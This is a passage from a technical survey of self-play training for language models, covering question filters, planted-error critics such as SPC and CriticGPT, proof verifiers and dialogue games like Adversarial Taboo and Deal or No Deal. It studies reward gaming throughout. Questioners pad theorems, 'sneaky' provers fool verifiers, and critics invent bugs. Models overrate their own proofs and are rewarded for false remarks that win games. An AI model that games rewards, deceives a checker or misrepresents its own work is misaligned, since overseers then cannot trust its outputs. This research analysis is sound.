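At a leak of 5 per cent, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training questions jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20 per cent, then collapsed to 0.004 at 40 per cent. Even then, the average over a wider mix of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at a leak of 70 per cent. A developer who watches a broad benchmark average could therefore miss the failure, while one who tracks the gap would have a warning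 at 5 per cent. Measuring the gap requires correct answers to a sample of the training questions, which people have to supply where no verifier exists.

The leak is the share of failed questions that get in, which can differ a lot from the share of the pool that is bad. A 5 per cent leak makes about 5 per cent of the new entries bad if half of all proposals fail the check, but 31 per cent if nine in ten fail.

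Training on a fixed set of questions seems to tolerate more error than a game does. Pu and colleagues cite a finding by Plesner and colleagues that a verifier with up to 15 per cent wrong labels still gives most of the benefit of a perfect one. In a game, bad questions also change what the questioner writes next, so one error can lead to more.

Relaxing the filter later in training didn't help. When the team kept it strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 per cent leak, the run matched the strict one until step 400, but at step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. The run with the same leak from the first step ended near 0.67, so either a late leak does more harm than an early one or single runs of this game vary a good deal. The exact thresholds may not carry over to another model or task.

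The strict game runs out of questions. Late in training, under 1 per cent of the questioner's proposals entered the pool. In the run with truth rewards throughout, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the answerer went back over stored questions, and levelled off after about 440. This shortage is a practical reason to want a looser filter, but leaks of up to 20 per cent didn't raise the share of usable proposals. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside questions.

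### Valid questions that teach nothing

A question can pass a perfect validity check and still be useless for training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every proof. A wrong proof can't earn a reward, so any decline has to come from the questions.

The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unsolved target, the questioner writes a related theorem that should be easier, and the answerer attempts each of the two eight times. The questioner's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. Difficulty is one minus the answerer's success rate on the new theorem, or zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. A third model, the Guide, assigns the quality score. All three models start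 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and the Guide stays frozen.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the questioner increasingly wrote long theorems whose conclusions were alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually took this form, against fewer than 10 per cent of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving one of the three alternatives is enough to prove "A or B or C", so the extra clauses can make a theorem harder to read without adding any mathematics worth learning. Without a Guide, the questioner supplied more solvable theorems than the full system did, but the answerer proved fewer targets.

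The Guide rates how relevant the new theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

with an automatic zero if complexity is 3 or 4. A relevant theorem (4) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no redundant premises scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of a possible 8. A string of unrelated alternatives scores 0, and because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, it earns nothing however hard it is.

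The Guide's benefit was modest. Curves fitted to the results predict that the full system would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the targets, against 65.5 per cent without the Guide. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously, though the full system was also ahead at every stage of training. Showing the questioner an unsolved target made more difference. When the questioner had neither the targets nor the Guide, the game did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A frozen questioner avoided the drift but soon stopped producing anything new, and it did worse than a trained questioner without a Guide.

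The Guide also depended on people to write its rubric. During a long trial run, the team read generated theorems, noted their flaws and added instructions against them. If a questioner found a different kind of padding, people might have to revise the rubric again. A low score from the Guide reduces the questioner's reward but doesn't stop the answerer from training on the theorem, though a system could also use the score to keep theorems out of training.

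### Filters for questions that nothing can run

Most questions people care about can't be checked by running a program or verifying a proof. For these questions, a filter has to rely on a judge's opinion, agreement among answers, or a source document.

*Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) describes an elaborate filter of the first kind. Two large models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, first make three yes-or-no checks on each question and answer: that the question doesn't give the answer away, that the answer is objective and verifiable, and that it is correct. They then award up to 12 points for qualities such as specificity and sound logic. A question enters training if it averages at least 8 points and doesn't score zero on any quality.

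The threshold of 8 is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many bad questions reach it. *RARE* (2026) provides such an estimate for a different filter, which uses a language model to reject illogical questions about financial, patent and legal documents. Eight researchers checked a sample of 120 questions that had passed and 120 that had failed. They found that 12 of the passing questions (10 per cent) were flawed and 59 of the rejected ones were sound, so nearly half of the rejections were mistakes.

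Passing flawed questions is the main danger, since rejecting sound ones mostly wastes computation. The share of flawed questions that pass corresponds to the leak in Pu and colleagues' experiment. In the sample, 12 of 73 flawed questions passed, a leak of 16 per cent, but the sample contained equal numbers of passes and failures by design. If the filter passed 80 per cent of questions in ordinary use, the same error rates among passed and rejected questions would imply a leak of 44 per cent, beyond the point at which the Python game collapsed. The comparison is rough because the flaws are of a different kind. The questioner in this case also had no reward for fooling the judge, and one trained with such a reward might find the judge's blind spots and raise the leak further.

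Judges do better when the check is narrow. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model wrote new forecasting questions that had to stand in a set logical relation to an existing question, and a judge removed those that didn't. A manual review of 150 approved cases, 50 for each of three relations, found no mistakes. At 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.98 per cent overall, or 5.82 per cent for any one relation. Checking a stated relation between two questions is a much narrower task than deciding whether a question is clear, solvable and worth asking.

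A written rubric also helps, at least when judges compare answers. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without a rubric, average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so several models did worse than guessing. A rubric raised the range to 0.64 to 0.84. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 0.36 to 0.75 but still got a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

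Agreement filters need no judge, but R-Zero's labels became less accurate each round. Accuracy fell further for the majority labels in *AERO* (2026), another game whose questions get harder. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. R-Zero used reference answers from GPT-4o for 200 questions per round, and AERO used reference answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Round | R-Zero, most common answer | AERO, most common answer | AERO, correction check |
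|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | | 35.1 | 50.9 |

AERO adds a correction check to vote counting. The model answers each question 16 times, and the system keeps questions on which the answers are neither nearly unanimous nor widely scattered. For each of the two most common answers, it then separately tells the model that the answer is probably wrong and that it should solve the problem again from the beginning. If both new solutions reach the same result, that result becomes the label; otherwise the question gets no label. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method raised the average over nine benchmarks from 45.7 to 48.5, compared with 46.9 for a version that used the most common answer as the label. By the fifth round, though, about half of the labels were wrong even with the check. The published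 examples suggest another weakness, since one question from that round requires two proofs and one value, and comparing final answers can't show whether the proofs are sound.

The decline seems to come from the questioner. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels questions from a fixed pool by agreement among its own answers, and the labels become more accurate over three rounds. *MILES* (2026) finds that, on fixed benchmark questions, labels with high agreement are more accurate than majority labels in general. A game can't simply keep the questions with high agreement, because near-unanimous answers give GRPO little training signal. R-Zero's three-to-seven rule discards these questions for that reason.

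The same rule does protect against some bad labels, because it throws out questions on which all the answers agree, including those with a unanimous wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 and its general reasoning average fell from 31.15 to 26.69. The loss could come from bad labels or from questions of the wrong difficulty, since the filter removes both.

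A small refinement is to compare how many answers agree with the most common one and how many agree with the runner-up. If six of ten answers to a question agree and the other four all differ from one another, the most common answer has six times the support of any other. If the other four agree with each other, as in the coat example, it has only one and a half times the support. R-Zero's rule treats the two cases alike. DiagEvo, the system in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), also filters by the ratio between the counts of the two most common answers. This removes questions with close votes, but it can't detect a misconception that most of the answers share.

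A source document can supply an answer that doesn't come from the players, which the other two filters lack. The questioner reads a passage and writes a question that the passage settles, and the answerer has to reply without seeing the passage. Bailey and colleagues list several games that draw on real data in this or other ways, including SPICE, which takes its questions from a body of documents. The filter then only has to check that the passage supports the stated answer and that the question makes sense without the passage. However, a model usually has to make both checks. The questions in *RARE* also came from documents, and one in ten of those that passed was still flawed.

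## Planting errors to train a critic

Once a question has passed the filter, the answerer replies, and a critic has to find any faults in the reply. To train a critic, a developer needs faulty solutions with the faults marked. OpenAI's PRM800K contains human verdicts on about 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why such labels are scarce. Only experts can spot a strong model's errors. Models change quickly, so labels for one model's mistakes may not suit the next. Single steps also have no answer key, so "incorrect" is hard to define. A model that learns only from right-or-wrong labels can score a step but can't explain what is wrong with it.

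Planting an error avoids much of this work. If a program changes a correct step, the location of the intended error is known before any critic reads the solution.

At first, people planted the errors. To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this. Raters agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a bug description to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and planted bugs.

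Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a model, the prover, write the faulty work. It was rewarded for convincing a small verifier model, using correct solutions to grade-school problems when given a "helpful" prompt and wrong ones when given a "sneaky" prompt. Solutions were checked against known answers. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the flaws became subtler. The method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes. The helpful prover was also less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it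 easy to check.

### One planted error in Self-Play Critic

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so Self-Play Critic (SPC) plants its errors in single steps. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the "sneaky generator", alters steps, and a second copy, the critic, judges them.

Both copies start with supervised fine-tuning on material from PRM800K. The generator learns from 13,000 examples in which GPT-4 explains how to turn a correct step into an incorrect one. It first picks one of five kinds of error: faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. The critic learns from 21,800 critiques. A reasoning model drafted them, GPT-4o shortened them, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the human label. The game needs no human labels beyond those used in this fine-tuning.

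The correct solutions to be altered then come from three solvers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion, so the critic trains on more than one style of reasoning.

Suppose a solver has written two steps for the coat problem, "The rise brings the price to 100 euros" and "The cut is 25 per cent of 100, or 25 euros." The generator changes the second to "The cut is 25 per cent of 80, or 20 euros." The same solver then finishes the problem several times from each version, say eight. It might reach the right answer, 75 euros, seven times from the original step and never from the altered one, for success rates of 88 and 0 per cent. The altered step then counts as wrong, because the rule requires a success rate of at least 75 per cent from the original and exactly 0 from the altered version.

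The critic receives the problem, the first step and the altered step. It writes a short analysis and a verdict. If it rejects the step, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it approves the step, the rewards are reversed. An altered step that fails the completion test never reaches the critic, and the generator gets −1 for it.

Before the game began, 21.5 per cent of the generator's alterations passed the test. With that last penalty, the share rose to 33.6 per cent after two rounds, but without it the share fell to 12.1 per cent.

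The system selects problems by difficulty, using rules similar to those for questioners. Each solver first attempts every problem four times, and the system drops the problems that the solver never solves. Problems solved once or twice make up about 90 per cent of the data, and easier ones make up the rest. In the first round, the critic trains on 6,400 critiques, half with correct verdicts and half with wrong ones. The inputs include unaltered correct steps, so a critic can't win by rejecting everything. The generator's 6,000 examples are divided equally among three kinds of alterations: those that failed the completion test, those that passed but didn't fool the critic, and those that passed and fooled the critic.

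The critic also judges each planted error four times. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, the system can pair a good critique with a bad one of the same step. The critic scored 76.8 on ProcessBench, a test described below, when trained on these pairs and 75.0 when trained without them.

### Where the completion test goes wrong

Completions show whether a particular solver can still reach the answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this is different from whether the step is correct. The coat problem can illustrate each kind of mismatch.

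| Altered step | Is it correct? | Successful completions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cut is 25 per cent of 80, or 20 euros." | No | 0 of 8 | The critic trains on a real error |
| "The cut is 25 euros, because discounts always apply to an item's highest price." | No, but the number is right | 8 of 8 | The error is lost and the generator gets −1 |
| "The cut is 20 euros", which one attempt then corrects | No | 1 of 8 | The error is lost and the generator gets −1 |
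| "The final price is 80 × (1 − 0.25²) euros." | Yes | 0 of 8, if the solver mishandles the square | The critic trains on a false label |

The system loses useful examples when the error is harmless or is repaired later. The generator also learns to avoid such errors, so the critic gets little practice at spotting a correct number reached by wrong reasoning. The sound but awkward step does more damage, because a critic that correctly approves it gets −1, and training then makes that correct verdict less likely.

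Chance adds to the problem. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that a success rate estimated from a few completions can change from one run to the next. If the solver's true success rate from a step is 20 per cent, eight attempts will all fail about 17 per cent of the time, and four attempts will all fail about 41 per cent of the time.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels from completions can hurt performance. They trained models to score individual steps and tested whether each could find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. The model trained on completion labels got a combined score of 40.1 out of 100. When a larger language model labelled the same 860,000 solutions, the score was 46.5. Training on a smaller set with human labels gave 56.5.

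On olympiad problems, the model trained on completion labels accepted only 41.3 per cent of the fully correct solutions, against 97.1 per cent for the model trained on a judge's labels. This would be expected if sound steps in hard problems were often labelled wrong because the solver couldn't finish. But a model trained on a different set of completion labels had the opposite fault, accepting 93.8 per cent of the correct solutions and locating only 7.4 per cent of the errors. SPC's test is stricter than either, because the solver must also do well from the original step. Its labels are probably cleaner, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report a human check of how many steps that passed the test were actually wrong.

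One remedy is to keep an example only when the completions and a judge place the error at the same step. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40 per cent of their data this way, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. In a game, this filter would also discard errors too subtle for the judge to catch, which are the ones a good generator should produce.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) compares the altered step with a reference solution instead of using completions. The comparison covers wording, names and numbers, and the order of operations. The generator gets +1 for an error the critic misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. SPC gives −1 in both of the last two cases. The critic also trains on errors from earlier generators so that it can still detect them.

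Solvers guided by this critic scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher than those guided by the strongest comparable method. The true gain may be smaller, because one competitor's published average is 72.6, while the plain mean of its five scores is 79.9. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, and I expect it to mislabel some valid steps that take a different approach from that solution.

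### Opponents of similar strength

After one round of SPC, the critic had improved more than the generator, and the new generator fooled the new critic with only 13.2 per cent of its valid errors. When the team added data from this match to the first round's data, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8 to 72.0. They then matched the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 per cent of the time. Using data from this second match in place of the first raised the score to 77.7.

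Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a one-sided game leads to overfitting and gives the critic little new to learn from. SPC balances right and wrong verdicts in the critic's training data, so a low win rate needn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts the critic trains on, but it may narrow the range of errors that led to them.

False labels could be another cause. Suppose 5 of every 100 altered steps that pass the completion test are sound, and the critic rightly approves all five. Those five would make up about 15 per cent of the generator's 32.5 wins against the original critic, and 38 per cent of its 13.2 wins against the stronger one. A better critic makes fewer real mistakes, so false labels account for a larger share of its apparent ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it compares only two pairings. Either way, a developer can keep old versions of both players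 and choose the pairing by its win rate.

### What the game added

ProcessBench contains solutions by 12 language models in which people have marked the first error. In SPC's version of the test, the critic sees one step at a time, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. DeltaBench does the same for long solutions by reasoning models. In each column below, guessing would score about 50.

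| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a prompt only | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt only | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a prompt only | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K to score steps | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| SPC before the game | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
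| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The game added 6.9 points on ProcessBench and 4.8 on PRM800K. Fine-tuning on the human-labelled data had already added 8.0 and 18.2 points to the same base model. The game was therefore useful as a second stage, but these results don't show that it could replace the fine-tuning.

The averages also hide some large changes in opposite directions. On PRM800K, the first round raised the share of errors caught from 74.2 to 86.1 per cent, but the share of sound steps approved fell from 67.8 to 59.4 per cent. The second round reversed that fall, and the critic then caught 76.9 per cent of errors and approved 74.8 per cent of sound steps. On DeltaBench, the critic caught fewer errors after the game than before it (52.8 per cent against 64.0), and its average rose only because it approved many more of the sound steps.

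In a more practical test, the critic checked a solver's work step by step, and the solver could retry a rejected step up to five times. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 78.0 to 83.0 per cent. The step-scoring model trained on PRM800K gave nearly the same result, 82.8 per cent. The critic didn't help a distilled reasoning model on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where accuracy was 53.8 per cent without it and 52.6 per cent with it.

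### Planted errors and natural ones

The errors in ProcessBench are natural, so SPC's gain there is evidence that practice on planted errors carries over to natural ones. CriticGPT's results also support this. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT was more precise and more thorough than a similar model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data. However, McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot, and the team listed this mismatch as a key limitation.

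In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer directly. They trained models of about one billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a note that it was a mistake and then the correct step. The team then cut solutions off just after an error and checked whether the model noticed it.

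| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99 to 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors occur in contexts where it is prone to make them, and that training on errors planted elsewhere doesn't teach it to notice its own. The kind of error planted is an unlikely explanation, because the team had modelled the planted errors on real ones. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, they drew 10,000 planted errors at the same point in the solution, and at least 95 per cent of the natural errors appeared in exactly the same form among the planted ones.

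This is a warning for games such as SPC, but not a direct test of them. The models were small and had to correct the kind of errors they would make themselves, whereas a separate critic may not share the solver's blind spots. The planter was also a fixed program, while SPC's generator learns from real mistakes and from whether its errors affect a solver. Starting from real mistakes seems sensible, since Wu and colleagues found that models given only a prompt often planted implausible errors or openly announced them. *CORRECT* (2025) likewise uses a small set of human-marked failures as templates for the errors it plants in the work of groups of language models.

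A developer can measure how much worse the critic does on natural errors than on planted ones by having people mark a few hundred natural errors and comparing the two detection rates. The comparison should list each type of error separately, because a good overall rate could hide the kind of omission found in CriticGPT.

### Critics that invent errors

A critic can also raise its detection rate by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Letting a judge decide the critic's reward adds an incentive to invent faults, because a false objection may sway the judge.

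Even a reward based on expert scores doesn't prevent this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. It lists a proof's faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its first reward was

format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the reply has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that misses the skipped case, invents an algebra mistake and also gives 0.5 gets the full reward of 1. The same weakness exists in SPC, whose rewards depend on the verdict and not on the explanation.

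Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's own analyses and used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, an analysis with an invented mistake might get a grade of 0, which reduces its reward from 1 to 0. An analysis that finds the skipped case but scores the proof too harshly, at 0, still gets 0.5.

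After this training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, those grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so part of the rise could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes. Grades from independent experts would be stronger evidence.

The model that writes the proofs is also rewarded for assessing them honestly, because it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The proof's score has a weight of 0.76 in the reward, and the remaining 0.24 depends on whether the model's self-assessment matches the verifier's score and passes the meta-verifier's check.

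The same checks can label new proofs without experts. The system runs the verifier several times on a proof, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. Shao and colleagues used only these automatic labels in their last two rounds of training. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

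The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. It used a long search that ran up to 64 checks on each candidate proof, so the result doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

Repeated checking works best when the checks fail independently. If each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a subtle flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it less than 4 per cent of the time. But all 64 come from the same model, and if that model can't recognise the flaw at all, the proof will still get a score of 1.

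## Multi-turn dialogue games: word games, negotiation, attack and defence

A critic of mathematics checks one finished solution, whereas each reply in a conversation has to fit what the other side has just said. Good training examples of long conversations are rare and expensive, but two models can produce them in large numbers by playing a game through dialogue. In a word game or a card game, a program can apply the rules and determine the winner, so the developer needs no judge. When one player tries to draw a harmful reply out of the other, no simple rule can settle who has won, so a person or a model has to read the conversation. The same is true of debates judged by a model, which a later section covers. Even a program that always identifies the winner correctly labels only the result, not the individual sentences that led to it.

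### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it in ordinary conversation. The attacker may not use the word. The defender isn't told the word but tries to work it out, and may announce one guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If nobody has won after a set number of turns, the game is a draw. A program lists the word's forms, such as its plural and past tense, and searches the messages for them.

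In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game to train two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, with a method they call SPAG. Neither model could follow the rules reliably at first, so both began by imitating GPT-4, which had played one game against itself for each of 30,000 common words. Each model then went through three rounds of playing against a copy of itself, with a list of 50,000 words, and training on the winner's turns. Cheng and colleagues left out the loser's turns because penalising them made training unstable and could damage the models' general language ability. They also mixed in ordinary instructions and replies to preserve the models' other skills.

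The winner's rewards across its turns add up to 1 and the loser's to −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Each turn gets 0.8 times as much as the player's next one, because later turns are assumed to do more to decide the game. If a player wins on its third turn, its three turns get about 26, 33 and 41 per cent of the reward. A quick win divides the reward among fewer turns, and both the games and the messages became shorter during training.

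LLaMA-2's average over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 52.6 after an imitation stage and three rounds of self-play in Taboo. When Cheng and colleagues followed the imitation stage with ordinary instruction data instead of games, the average reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for only 1.4 points of the gain. The same comparison on Baichuan-2 leaves just under one point. Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 on two guessing games in which the players have no reason to work against each other, and with either game it scored slightly below the untrained model. They attribute the difference to the rivalry in Taboo, but the guessing games also supplied fewer transcripts, and one of them was only about cities.

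### A false sentence can win

Suppose the secret word is "moon". The attacker asks whether the defender likes the seaside, then remarks that the tides come from the wind. The defender correctly replies that they come mainly from the moon, and loses by saying the word. SPAG would train the model on the attacker's two turns and discard the defender's. The false remark would get 56 per cent of the reward and the harmless question 44 per cent, because SPAG weights turns by their likely influence on the result, not their truth.

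In a similar case from the published transcripts, the secret word was "demand" and the attacker asked what drives the need for certain jobs. The defender sensibly answered that demand for goods and services does, and lost because it had said the secret word.

The model learns to make the false remark under a prompt that tells it to play the attacker, which might confine the habit to the game. But SPAG relies on skills transferring from the game to other tasks, so a developer can't assume that bad habits won't transfer too. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their models learned to bluff or cheat.

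One remedy is to check each sentence before training. In the example, this would remove the remark about the wind and could keep the defender's correction as a good reply to a mistaken claim, even though the defender lost. But the check needs ground truth or a judge, and the main attraction of a game with fixed rules was that it needed neither.

### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a poker game with three cards) and a simple negotiation. A program decides the winner in all three. One model plays both sides and learns from the loser's turns as well as the winner's. It is rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

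Like Multi-Agent Evolve, the system subtracts the average reward for each role, but it keeps a separate running average for each game. Suppose a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and the first player in noughts and crosses wins 70 per cent of the time and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.4, so a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, a win counts as +1.4 and a loss as −0.6. The model therefore gets no credit for going first. Without these averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

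All of a player's turns in a game get the same credit, so a blunder in a game the model wins counts as a good move. Over many games, these errors should roughly cancel. The credit for a false claim that helps a player win won't cancel, because such claims occur more often in wins than in losses. Rewarding them could matter in a negotiation, though it hardly matters in noughts and crosses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and two that cover science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 winning game transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the averages.

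| Model | Before training | Imitating the larger model's games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two models, which had already had instruction or reasoning training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

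Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that the games teach ways of reasoning that carry over to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures fit their argument, but case analysis could also become more common because the model writes out more of its reasoning.

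A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that the games taught the base models to follow instructions and reason before answering, which ordinary instruction tuning also does. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, over six games, three of which weren't in the training, the base model won 18.7 per cent of the time, the model trained on the other three won 59.5 per cent, and an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6 per cent. A developer whose model already has these skills should expect gains closer to those in the last two rows of the table.

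The choice of opponent still mattered. Training against random moves led to collapse. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0 to 62.5 per cent but improved less on the benchmarks than the self-play model. In self-play, the model won between 50 and 53 per cent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. As in Self-Play Critic, an even match seems to make better training data, but it isn't evidence of progress, since two copies that had stopped improving would also each win about half their games.

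### Cooperation and competition in Deal or No Deal

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. The players discuss the division, and then each submits a private list of the items it will take. If the two lists add up to exactly the items available, each player scores the total value of its items. Otherwise both get zero.

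Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied how much each player gains or loses from the other's score. If a player's own items are worth *X* to it and the other player's items are worth *Y* to the other player, its reward is

*X* + λ*Y*.

If a deal gives one player 6 points and the other 4, their rewards are 6 and 4 in the semi-competitive game (λ = 0), 10 each in the cooperative game (λ = 1), and 2 and −2 in the strictly competitive game (λ = −1).

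Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in each round, for up to ten rounds. Each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side. The researchers kept the transcripts with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model on them. They also paid crowd workers to play against the models and collected 1,175 of these dialogues.

| Before and after self-play | Cooperative | Semi-competitive |
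|---|---|---|
| Mean score against a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 |
| Mean score with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Games with people that ended in a deal | 32.7% → 64.0% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

When a model plays against a copy of itself, the highest possible average score is 15 in the cooperative game and 7.5 in the semi-competitive one. When it played with people, its cooperative score peaked at 11.6 and began to decline before the tenth round.

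Training improved the model's ability to reach a deal more than its ability to bargain. In semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not trend upward over the rounds of training. After training, only 49 per cent of semi-competitive games and 38 per cent of cooperative games with people ended in a division that neither player could improve on without hurting the other. A single round of fine-tuning on successful cooperative games by GPT-4 also achieved much of the gain, bringing the model's score with people to 11.0. Further self-play raised this only to 11.7.

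Under strict competition, the model reached more deals with its copy but didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary trials with people about 95 per cent of games ended without a deal. It had learned to submit the list of items its opponent should get, instead of its own. When two copies both do this, their lists can still be compatible, so self-play rewarded the habit. When a person submits their own items as normal, both players claim the same items and the deal fails. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that so few games earned any reward, which left the model to learn from a few odd successes. A developer can catch such private conventions by regularly testing the model against an opponent that hasn't trained with it.

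In the semi-competitive game, the dialogues also became shorter and less varied, and the number of different words in each round's 500 games fell. Shorter dialogues contain fewer different words anyway, so the word count somewhat exaggerates the loss of variety. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments more often ended without a deal, so the filter removed them. In the cooperative game, where players benefit from sharing everything they know, dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded. The semi-competitive scores rose substantially over the same training, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the loss of variety.

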